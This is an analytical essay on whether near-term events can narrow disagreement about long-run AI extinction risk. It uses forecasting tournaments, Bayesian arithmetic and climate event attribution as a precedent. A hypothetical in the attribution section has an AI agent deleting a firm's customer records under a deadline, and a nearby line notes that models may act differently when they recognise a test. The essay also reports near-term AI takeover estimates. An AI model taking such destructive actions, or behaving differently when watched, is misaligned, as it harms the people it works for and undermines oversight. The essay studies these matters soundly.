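# Can near-term events settle disagreements about long-run AI risk?

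## What is the disagreement, and why not wait and see?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or some comparably permanent loss, such as people losing control over their own future. One concern is misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Another is that people will deliberately use AI to do enormous harm. Estimates of the risk this century from well-informed researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies range from about one in a thousand to one in four or higher.

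Governments deciding how tightly to regulate AI rely on some such number, usually without stating it, so it would help to narrow the range well before 2100. One idea comes from climate science, where researchers estimate how much warming changed the odds of a particular heatwave. Similarly, there may be AI events that happen, or fail to happen, within a few years, whose causes investigators can establish, and which should change people's views of the long run. Whether that works depends largely on what the two sides disagree about.

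### What each number measures

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Extinction included any case in which AI reduced the world's population below 5,000.

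Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its standing panel of experts about a milder outcome. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this outcome as a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel's median probability for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 5%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and higher assuming rapid AI progress. Four leading AI models, given a similar question that September, had a median of 12.3%.

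The highest group median comes from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety answered a survey ahead of a meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The question did not restrict the cause to AI.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome, by 2100 | Median |
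|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 25% |

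One person could hold the 3%, 5% and 25% estimates without contradiction. Permanent disempowerment need not kill anybody, and one of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment. The 2022 experts gave an estimate four times as high for the death of a tenth of humanity as for extinction. Other studies set a much lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counts a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing at least that much harm within five years. Figures that individuals quote in interviews are even less clearly defined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that many of these people give no time frame and mean different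 things by "doom".

Even the format of the answer affects people's estimates. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* discussed a side experiment in which members of the public gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. The format probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody in that discussion knew how much less.

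Part of the apparent gap comes from differing definitions, and part reflects who took part, since the safety leaders were attending a meeting about existential risk. A large gap remains when both sides answer the same question. In the tournament, the estimates differed by a factor of eight. For a follow-up in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately recruited two groups, of eleven people each, that strongly disagreed with each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports their median estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group.

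### Why waiting fails

An argument about next month's inflation ends when the statistics come out. With long-run AI risk, if the pessimists are right, the answer will come too late for anyone to use it, and in the worst case nobody will be left to compare the forecasts with what happened.

Some of the people most worried think that moment is close. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported in September that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that by November Christiano was talking about a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and notes that there are many sceptics. If Christiano is right, it could be too late to act after waiting a few years to find out.

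If the sceptics are right, waiting will provide little evidence of it. The tournament's AI experts gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 0.73%. Both groups therefore expected no such catastrophe by then, so its absence would be only weak evidence for one forecast over the other.

Repeated forecasts would normally settle a disagreement like this. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, anyone can check by collecting a few hundred days with that forecast and counting the wet ones. But there is only one twenty-first century, and forecasts of 3% and 0.38% are both consistent with the event not happening.

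The tournament's designers faced this problem because they wanted to pay people for accuracy. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring instead. Each person forecast the event and also predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say, and those who best predicted other people's answers scored higher. In both groups, high scorers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This doesn't necessarily support the sceptics, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

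### Why more argument has not helped

The tournament also tested whether the two sides could resolve their disagreement through discussion. Participants refined their forecasts over four stages, working in teams and writing out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. The researchers find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory prescribes, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when embarrassing feedback is a more distant prospect. The strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

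Participants gave more mundane explanations. In the comments under the institute's announcement, they described teams of about a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that took more than a week. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The format probably explains some of the failure to converge, but not all of it, because the 2023 follow-up was much more intensive and had much the same result. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but converged very little. The two groups were closer on the probability of a broader set of severe harms from AI over the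 next thousand years. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%, so a good part of their disagreement may be about timing.

### Which disagreements an event could settle

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where the two sides disagree, using interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and to label each premise as a factual claim (current or forecast), a causal belief, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by different speakers and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled something else.

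Causal beliefs made up 40.1% of the roots of disagreement, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0%, values 11.1%, and definitions the rest. Facts made up 38.6% of the premises speakers offered, so speakers disagreed about facts comparatively little given how often they argued from them.

One pair is Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence in the long run. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the historical pattern of developing countermeasures after each new technology applies when there is no second chance.

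The exact percentages may be unreliable. The podcast guests are not a representative sample of any group, language models did the sorting, and speakers left around 40% of their definitions and value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked only the extraction, not the later step of finding the disagreements. Still, Koçak and colleagues point out that the 2023 follow-up, in which opponents engaged with each other for months, also found differences over causes and forecasts where one might have expected differences over values.

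Disagreements about forecasts are the easiest for events to settle. If LeCun expects gradual progress and someone else expects a sudden jump, the next few years will favour one of those forecasts. Causal disagreements are harder to settle. LeCun holds that personal AI assistants will screen out manipulative AI much as a spam filter screens email. The failure of a large manipulation campaign would support his claim if the assistants stopped it, but not if the attackers were simply incompetent, so somebody would have to work out why it failed before it could count as evidence. Near-term events cannot settle some other claims at all. Yampolskiy claims that nobody can guarantee safety *permanently*, which ten safe years would not refute.

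No event can settle a disagreement about definitions, although the two sides can end it by agreeing on wording beforehand. Events can't settle disagreements about values either. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) describes critics who think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from existing harms such as discrimination, and others who reject the idea of assessing such risks objectively. An indicator will not persuade the second group and may do little to change the first group's view. People can also consider a risk unlikely and still make it a priority. The tournament's superforecasters gave low probabilities for AI risk but still allocated AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

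### Indicators and how much they should move people

The ultimate question is the long-run claim in dispute, such as "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100". An indicator is a near-term event or measurement whose outcome should change the probability of that claim. It resolves when someone decides it yes or no, by a stated date, under criteria written in advance. An indicator is a crux for anyone whose view it would change.

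A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, so people can use it to state in advance how an outcome would change their views. After the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% for human extinction from AI by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070. The same people's median without that condition had been 0.225%.

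The rule for how far evidence should move a forecast is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, an invented indicator might be that investigators confirm, by the end of 2030, that an AI system caused a nationwide blackout in a rich country. Suppose this has a 30% chance of happening if the world is heading for an AI catastrophe and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 30/10, or 3. Someone who starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1:19, would move to odds of 3:19, or about 14%. If 2030 ends without such a confirmation, the ratio is 70/90, and the same person's probability falls to about 3.9%.

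A ratio of 3 is respectable evidence, but it would not bring the two groups of 2023 closer. If both accepted it, the median sceptic would go from 0.12% to 0.36% and the median concerned participant from 20% to about 43%, so the gap in percentage points would more than double. Moving the median sceptic to 20% would take a combined ratio of about 200, or nearly five independent pieces of evidence as strong as the blackout. The two groups would get closer only if they interpreted the evidence differently, or if one expected it and the other did not.

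The same arithmetic shows that waiting would do little to settle the disagreement. If we treat the tournament's two medians for 2050 as rival theories, the chance of no AI catastrophe by then is 99.27% on the superforecasters' view and 95% on the experts', a ratio of about 1.05. After more than two decades without a catastrophe, someone who began undecided between the two views would be only 51% in favour of the superforecasters'.

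A useful indicator therefore has to resolve soon enough to inform decisions. It also needs a cause that investigators can identify. Suppose, in the blackout example, that ordinary faults give a 50% chance of a nationwide blackout over the same period anyway, and nobody can tell an AI-caused blackout from an ordinary one. The chance of seeing at least one blackout is then 65% if catastrophe is coming and 55% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.2, and the person who would have raised their estimate from 5% to 14% raises it to just under 6%.

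This is likely to come up in practice. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the forecasters most often expected such an event to start with AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or with cyberattacks. Power grids and computer networks already failed regularly long before AI was involved.

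## How did climate scientists link single weather events to warming, and did it settle the argument?

Heatwaves happened long before human emissions warmed the climate, just as blackouts happened long before AI. So after each disaster, climate scientists used to give much the same answer, that warming makes such events more common but nobody can blame it for this one. The field of event attribution grew up in response. Its researchers estimate how much human emissions changed the odds of a particular heatwave, but they still don't claim to know what caused it.

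### The calculation

Researchers first use the event to set a threshold. They choose a variable, an area and a period, such as a region's average temperature from June to August, and then count every summer at least as hot as the one that occurred, so their result describes that whole group of summers.

They then estimate two probabilities. P1 is the chance of crossing the threshold in any given year in today's climate, which they work out from weather records and climate models. P0 is the chance in a counterfactual climate without human emissions. Nobody has measurements from that world, so researchers simulate it, or use the climate of the late nineteenth century as a stand-in. Two summary figures follow:

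probability ratio = P1 / P0

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − P0 / P1

Suppose a region's summer temperatures follow a bell curve, and emissions have raised the average by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much summers usually vary) without changing the spread. A summer three standard deviations above the old average is only two and a half above the new one. The yearly probability of a summer at least that hot has risen from 0.135%, or about once in 740 years, to 0.62%, or about once in 160. The probability ratio is 4.6 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.78. Over a very long run of years at today's rate, 78% of such summers would be in excess of the number expected without warming, though the calculation gives no way to tell which ones.

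The two figures give the same information on different scales. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a fraction of 0.5, and a ratio of 10 to a fraction of 0.9. Above 10, even large increases in the ratio barely change the fraction.

### The summer of 2003

In January 2003, floodwater from the Thames was about 30 centimetres from the kitchen door of the Oxford climate scientist Myles Allen. Someone from the UK Met Office had just said on the radio that it was impossible to attribute this particular flood to past emissions. Allen wondered whether it was impossible in principle or only for the time being. *Q&A* (Tandon, 2024), a history of the field for the website Carbon Brief, recounts the episode. The article that resulted, *Liability for climate change* (Allen, 2003), had an openly legal purpose and opens with the question of whether anyone will ever be able to sue over damage to the climate.

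The summer of 2003, only months later, was the hottest on record in central and western Europe, and the heat killed an estimated 20,000 people. Peter Stott of the Met Office, D. A. Stone and Allen used it as the test case for the first formal attribution study of a weather event, which they published in 2004.

Climate scientists studying Europe's hot summer of 2003 took the average summer temperature over a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean, and set a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961 to 1990 average. Only 2003 had crossed it since the record began in 1851. They first showed that summers in the region had warmed by more than natural causes could explain. Then they used a climate model to simulate European summers with and without human influence, and compared how often summers crossed the threshold in each case.

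The summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007), which assesses climate research for governments, gave the best estimate of the fraction of attributable risk as 0.75, equivalent to a fourfold increase in probability. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives the range as between twofold and tenfold. Stott and colleagues used the bottom of that range for their main conclusion that human influence had very likely "at least doubled" the risk. Doubling matters to lawyers because civil courts often ask whether a cause is more likely than not to be responsible for a harm, and a fraction above 0.5 seems to meet that test.

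The IPCC also listed reasons the estimate could be wrong. Stott and colleagues assumed that warming had moved the average and left the year-to-year variability unchanged, but there was some evidence that European summers had become slightly more variable. Slow changes in Atlantic circulation might also have contributed. A season-long average over half a continent is weak evidence about a week of extreme heat in one city. The IPCC accepted the change in probability but still held that nobody could attribute an individual event to warming.

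### Answers within days

Journals take months or years to publish a study, and by then most people have forgotten the weather event it covers. In 2015 a group of researchers set up World Weather Attribution to produce results within days or weeks. The group posts its reports on its own website. Its method has been peer reviewed, though the individual reports usually have not.

Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, set that method out in eight steps. The group picks an event by the harm it did, then defines it. Next, it fits a statistical curve for extremes to the weather records, letting the curve shift as the planet warms, to find how rare the event is now and how much rarer it used to be. Records alone can't show why the event became more common, so the group then uses climate models. A model has to be detailed enough to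 produce that kind of event, and has to produce it through realistic weather and about as often as it really occurs. Some models fail badly, such as those the group found when studying the 2015 Chennai floods, which had a ceiling on daily rainfall with no basis in physics.

The group wants at least two models that pass. It runs the comparison in each and combines the results with the trend in the records. The last two steps are to assess how exposed and vulnerable people were and to decide how to explain the findings.

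Scientists quite often find that climate change had little to do with an extreme event. World Weather Attribution's *Pathways and Pitfalls in extreme event attribution* describes the São Paulo drought of 2014–15, which warming had not made worse. The city's population had grown by about 20% in 20 years, water use per person had grown faster, and the supply system had not kept up. A study of the 2021 food crisis in Madagascar found that climate change played at most a small part.

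Other studies end without an answer. Storms like those that hit Europe in January 2018 became slightly more likely in the models but much less likely in the records. The researchers suspect that more buildings, trees and wind turbines have slowed the wind near the ground, an effect the models leave out. After the 2022 drought in the Sahel, the group found no climate signal in the region's rainfall. Friederike Otto, one of its founders, said the researchers couldn't tell whether the data was poor, they had measured the wrong thing, or there was no signal.

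### Taking the weather as given

The standard method works worst for the events people most want explained. In June 2021 a heatwave in the Pacific north-west of North America broke some local records by more than 6°C. Nicholas Leach, an Oxford researcher, told Tandon that models often give such an event zero probability in both today's climate and the past one. The ratio of the two probabilities is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

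An alternative, the storyline approach, starts from the weather that occurred. Researchers identify what produced the event, such as a stalled area of high pressure over dry soil, and simulate the same conditions in a warmer and a cooler world. This lets them estimate how much worse warming made the event, without estimating how often such weather occurs. One such study concluded that the 2003 European heatwave and the 2010 Russian one would have been 2.5–4°C cooler without climate change.

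Storyline studies avoid the part of the problem that climate models handle worst, the circulation of the atmosphere. But if warming has changed how often high pressure stalls, a storyline study will miss it. Storyline researchers said that probability studies overlook real effects because noise in the simulated circulation hides them, and their opponents said that storyline studies find effects that aren't there.

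Philip and colleagues warn that the conditions behind a record-breaking event were close to ideal for it, so almost any change to them, including a cooler climate, may make the simulated event milder. They recommend simulating a warmer world as well. If the event is milder there too, the apparent effect of warming may come from having chosen such an unusual event.

Estimates of climate change's effect on a single event can differ widely, as they did for the Pacific north-west heatwave. World Weather Attribution estimated that the heatwave was roughly a once-in-1,000-years event even in today's climate, and that climate change had made it at least 150 times more likely. Leach and colleagues ran a weather forecasting model from various starting points, between three days and several months before the peak. A forecast started three days ahead closely reproduces the real weather, as in a storyline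 study, while one started in spring produces something closer to the weather of a random June. They concluded that climate change had made the heatwave 1.3°C hotter and eight times more likely.

The two teams put the fraction of attributable risk at 99.3% or more and at 87.5%, so they agree that warming accounts for most of the risk. Their estimates of how many times more likely warming made the event differ by a factor of almost 19. Tandon reports that the hostility between the camps has faded and that many researchers now use both methods.

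### The objections

World Weather Attribution found that defining the event was "both much harder and more important" than its members had expected. In the invented region above, warming of half a standard deviation multiplies the chance of a once-in-740-years summer, three standard deviations above the old average, by 4.6. It multiplies the chance of a summer one standard deviation above that average by only 1.9. The choice of area also affects the result, because temperatures vary less from year to year across a large region than in a single town. If the town's summers vary twice as much as the region's, the same warming multiplies the chance of a three-standard-deviation summer there by 2.2.

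The 2003 study is open to this criticism. It defined the event as a whole season across a continent, while World Weather Attribution notes that the deaths came mainly in cities during the ten hottest days. The group now tries to match the definition to the conditions that caused the damage. This limits researchers' freedom to choose a definition, but they still have to decide whether a drought means too little rain, dry soil or an empty reservoir.

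The fraction of attributable risk is the share of an event's probability that came from warming, but some researchers have also misread it as a share of the damage. One team estimated that the fraction for Hurricane Harvey's rainfall was about three-quarters, multiplied it by roughly $90 billion of damage, and attributed $67 billion to climate change. Without warming, though, the storm might have been only somewhat drier and still have flooded houses. Some of the same researchers later published a warning against using the figure this way. Damage also depends on preparation, which is one reason World Weather Attribution mostly sticks to temperature, rainfall and wind. In Europe, deaths per degree of heat fell by a factor of two or three after governments introduced heat plans.

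The choice of which events to study can also bias the results. Carbon Brief's map of published studies shows that climate change made three-quarters of the events analysed more likely or more intense, but that isn't an estimate for extreme weather in general. Philip and colleagues acknowledge that even a neutral rule for choosing events produces a bias, because the kinds of event that warming has made rarer are less often available to study. They add that many researchers seem to make the bias worse by choosing events where they expect a positive result. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, also points out that nobody studies the cold snaps that didn't happen. It cites research finding that between 1980 and 2018 cold extremes declined faster than hot extremes grew. World Weather Attribution picks events without regard to the result it expects, and it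 publishes its negative findings, but neither practice can add the missing cold snaps to the sample.

How much to trust a result depends heavily on the type of weather. Heat is the easiest case, since it follows fairly directly from a warmer atmosphere and the records are long. Floods are harder. Pall (2011) studied the autumn 2000 floods in England and Wales. Emissions raised the flood risk by more than 20% in nine out of ten of its model results, but by more than 90% in only two out of three. In July 2026 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a new assessment of the field by 14 experts, ten years after their previous one. Eos' *We're getting better at knowing when climate change is to blame* reports that the experts found considerable progress and a clear human influence on several kinds of extreme weather. According to VX News' *Attribution of Extreme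 Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts* (2026), they ranked severe convective storms, the thunderstorms that bring hail and tornadoes, lowest and saw room for improvement on every hazard.

The Cato Institute's best examples involve hazards that are harder to link to warming. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, World Weather Attribution said with high confidence that climate change had made them more likely, although none of the trends it had measured or modelled was statistically significant. The group argued that its separate lines of evidence agreed with each other and with earlier research. Several weak results that agree can together be strong evidence, but only to the extent that they are independent. In 2018, before Hurricane Florence made landfall, another team published an estimate of how climate change was affecting the storm. The team's revised figures were about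 ten times smaller, and it traced the error to its simulations of the storm without climate change.

The counterfactual is the hardest part of an attribution study to check, because nobody can compare it with what happened. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (November 2025) showed in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* how much can go wrong at this step. They trained five machine-learning models on 17,910 days of wildfire in California between 2003 and 2020, including 380 days when a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. Each model estimated the chance of such growth from the weather and the land, first under the recorded conditions and then with temperature and dryness set to pre-industrial levels.

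The models were about equally good at telling extreme days from ordinary ones, scoring between 0.86 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet on 159 of the 380 extreme days (41.84%), they disagreed about whether warming raised or lowered the risk. In further tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew the right answer, a model's score for predicting fires was a poor guide to its error in attributing them.

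Pooling the days removed most of the disagreement between the models. In all five, warming then increased the risk, by between 22% and 40%. Chou and colleagues recommend reporting pooled estimates from several models, and warn that in court each side could choose the model that suits it. Their result doesn't apply directly to heatwave studies, most of which use physical simulations of the atmosphere. But anyone basing an argument on one event should be uneasy that five respectable models can agree about California's fires in general and contradict each other about a particular day.

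Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argues in *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?* that attributing a single event is impossible. He reasons that weather is chaotic, so tiny disturbances lead to completely different weather within a couple of weeks, and two centuries of human activity have altered the atmosphere far more than that. Without that activity, he says, Hurricane Dorian would not have existed in 2019. He compares asking whether the storm would have been slightly drier to asking what colour your eyes would be if your mother had married someone else.

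This is a serious problem for claims about what a particular storm would have been like, including storyline studies if people read them literally. It matters much less for the probability ratio. Someone who loads a die to double the chance of a six can't tell which sixes the loading caused, but can say that half of them are extra. Pielke accepts statements of that kind about long-term weather statistics. The remaining dispute is whether a study prompted by one disaster, with a threshold taken from that disaster, counts as a statement about statistics.

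Critics also question the motives. Pielke calls litigation against fossil fuel companies the "sole motivating factor" behind the field, and the Cato Institute's author thinks publicity is the main reason for the rush to publish. Allen's article does show that liability was on the agenda from the start, and World Weather Attribution says openly that it publishes quickly because people are paying attention then. It is harder to believe that litigation is the sole motive of a group that reported that climate change had not worsened São Paulo's drought. The Cato Institute's author also knows of no World Weather Attribution report that changed substantially after peer review. The critics' side has its own interests. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) described in June how allies of the fossil fuel industry were attacking the field. Both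 sides now have money at stake. In 2024 Vermont passed a law to charge large emitters for damage from extreme weather, using attribution studies to calculate the bill.

### Which came first

Scientists found evidence of human influence on the climate before they began attributing single weather events to it, so event studies did not settle their disagreement about global warming. In 1990 the IPCC thought it was not yet possible to attribute even a large part of the observed warming to greenhouse gases. By 2001, two years before Allen's article and three before the first study of a heatwave, it found consistent evidence of a human signal in the climate record of the previous 35 to 50 years. As temperature records grew longer and methods improved, researchers had searched the global records, rather than single events, for the pattern, or "fingerprint", that the physics of human influence predicted.

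Event attribution depends on that earlier work. Stott and colleagues first showed that European summers had warmed more than natural causes could explain, and they simulated a world without emissions using a model that already included the physics of greenhouse gases. Someone who rejected that physics in 2004 had no reason to accept either probability in the ratio.

Someone who did accept them could use the probability ratio as a likelihood ratio for the claim that human emissions have changed the climate. With a ratio of 4, one summer like 2003 would raise their confidence in that claim from 50% to 80%, or from 5% to about 17%. Even that overstates the evidence, because researchers chose the summer after seeing how extreme it was. A long record of mostly unremarkable temperatures can be stronger evidence than one extreme heatwave, because 20 independent observations with a ratio of only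 1.3 each have a combined ratio of about 190.

Event attribution did not settle the scientific dispute over warming. It applied a settled theory to particular places and dates, which opened new disputes about method and about who should pay. Most of its leading critics do not deny the warming trend. Pielke accepts that scientists can detect changes in climate and identify their causes, and the Cato Institute accepts the IPCC's conclusion that human activity is behind the rise in extreme heat. This precedent is less encouraging for AI than it first looks, because there is no agreed theory of long-run AI risk to apply.

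The studies have still had practical consequences. About 2,000 older Swiss women used an attribution study, alongside other evidence, in a case they won against their government at the European Court of Human Rights in 2024. Planners can also use P1, the estimated probability of such an event in today's climate, even if they have no interest in blame. World Weather Attribution found that rain like that which paralysed Jakarta in January 2014 could be expected every 4 to 13 years, so the city needed better flood defences whatever the role of climate change.

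### Do the findings change minds?

The public argument about climate change continued long after 2001, and two large experiments suggest that attribution has a small effect on it.

In *Communicating the links between climate change and heat waves*, Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 3,902 American adults a few months after the July 2023 heatwave. Some read that climate change had made the heatwave's high temperatures at least five times more likely, others read the same finding in different words, and a control group read about cheetahs. Before reading anything, 53% thought climate change had made the heatwave "a lot" or "extremely" more likely. The most effective wording, "400% more likely", raised that share by 6 percentage points compared with the cheetah text. The equivalent wording "5 times more likely" raised it by 5 points.

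A description of the heatwave that never mentioned climate change also shifted people's beliefs. The researchers suspect it reminded people of news reports they had already seen. The standard message, that the heatwave had become five times as likely, had no effect on support for government action. One version slightly increased support by explaining that a heatwave that might once have come every five years was now likely every year.

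The same team repeated the exercise with 10,813 people in India, the UK and the US. *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sentence attributing floods or heatwaves to climate change raised belief in the link by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Support for government action rose by at most 0.03 of a standard deviation, which is close to zero, and British participants accounted for most of that rise. Only 3.2% of people clicked on a link to learn more.

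The experiments may overstate even the effect on belief, because participants read that scientists had found a link and then, in the same sitting, answered a question about whether there was one. Neither experiment shows whether the change lasted a week. On the other hand, each message was only a sentence or a few paragraphs long, and years of coverage might have a larger effect. In the second experiment, the most doubtful participants changed their views the most, and neither experiment found that sceptics became more sceptical in response. This is the most encouraging result here for anyone hoping that evidence about events can narrow a disagreement, although the narrowing was slight.

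*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support*, a study of 71,922 people in 68 countries, found that people who linked extreme weather to climate change were more likely to support climate policies, while exposure to most types of extreme weather was not associated with support. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already favour climate policy may be quicker to attribute a flood to climate change. Thomas-Walters and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that in the US, ideology and party predict people's beliefs about climate change better than their experience of extreme weather does.

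## How can one tell that AI caused an event?

A heatwave study compares the probability of an event in today's world with its probability in a world without emissions. Determining whether AI caused a rise in graduate unemployment or a wave of data breaches requires the same kind of comparison, with a world without AI. Records supply today's figure, but the figure for a world without AI has to be estimated, and most of what climate scientists used to estimate theirs is missing or weaker for AI.

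### What carries over from the weather

Climate scientists simulate what would have happened without climate change, using models tested against decades of recorded weather. No economist has a comparable model of the labour market that could estimate, to within a few per cent, what employment would have been since 2022 without chatbots. Researchers instead use a substitute for the world without AI, such as workers in jobs that AI affects less, or the continuation of an old trend. Any substitute also differs from that world in ways unrelated to AI.

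The record of AI's effects is also short. The study of the 2003 heatwave used a temperature series that began in 1851. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are only four years of data on the effects of chatbots. Those years also included the aftermath of a pandemic and a steep rise in interest rates. AI has changed over that period, and in a review of the labour research, the think tank Brookings warns that even solid findings about one generation of models could quickly become obsolete.

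Researchers must also choose what to measure. The concentration of carbon dioxide is a single number, nearly the same everywhere, but most studies of AI and jobs rely on "exposure", a rating of how much a language model could help with an occupation's tasks. Some of these ratings come from human judges and others from language models, and they don't fully agree with each other or with data on who uses AI. For example, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on use.

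Whether there are enough similar events depends on the case. Data breaches are common. Payroll records cover millions of workers, but the US labour market has been through the arrival of chatbots only once. A nationwide blackout caused by AI would have hardly any precedents.

Effects are in some ways easier to attribute to AI than weather is to emissions. Emissions warm the entire atmosphere, so researchers have no unaffected Europe to use as a comparison. AI spreads unevenly, so they can compare firms and workers that use it heavily with the many that barely use it. Experimenters can also give AI to some people and withhold it from others. When a model does something harmful, they can rerun it in the same situation hundreds of times with one thing changed, whereas climate scientists could rerun only a simulation of the summer of 2003.

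### Four methods

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system. Apart from the AI, the groups differ only by chance, so researchers can observe the counterfactual in the group without it. Several trials have found large productivity gains on particular tasks, though the Brookings review mentions one in which AI made software developers slower. Researchers have also used this design to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. However, a trial can't show how an effect spreads. If a call-centre worker answers 15% more queries an hour, that might lead the firm to lay off a colleague, or it might let the firm cut its prices and win enough customers to hire another worker.

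Researchers can study AI's effects in the real economy by comparing how groups that AI affects to different degrees changed after it arrived, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The method assumes that the groups would have changed in parallel without AI. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before AI arrived. They can also test another possible cause by looking at people it should also have affected, such as older workers in the same occupations.

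Forensic investigators start from one incident and work backwards through logs, account records and the instructions a system received. They can establish which system did what, and in what order. They can also rule AI out as a cause, as Microsoft did for its outage in November 2026. They are much less able to establish what would have happened without AI. For example, logs may show that an attacker had a chatbot write malicious code, but not whether he could have written it himself. The logs also often belong to the company whose product is under suspicion.

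Rerunning the system fills part of that gap. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, deletes a firm's customer records while trying to free up disk space before a midnight deadline. An investigator restores the same version of the model, the same instructions and a copy of the files. Because the model's output is partly random, she runs the task 1,000 times, and the agent deletes the records in 120 of them. She then removes only the deadline, which gives her a cleaner counterfactual than any weather study has, and gets 10 deletions in another 1,000 runs. The probability ratio is 12, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 23, and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.92.

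An investigator can rerun an incident in which an AI agent deleted files under a deadline, this time changing the deadline, but the result is easy to misread. An incident picked out because it was alarming is likely to be milder when rerun with almost any change. A careful investigator would therefore also change something irrelevant, such as a folder's name, to see how far the deletions fall anyway. She needs the exact model, which its developer may have withdrawn. She can copy the files but not the people and live websites the agent was dealing with, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Above all, the rerun measures only the effect of the deadline. To measure the effect of AI, she would have to know what the firm would have used instead, perhaps a tired technician with the same deadline.

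### Young workers and chatbots

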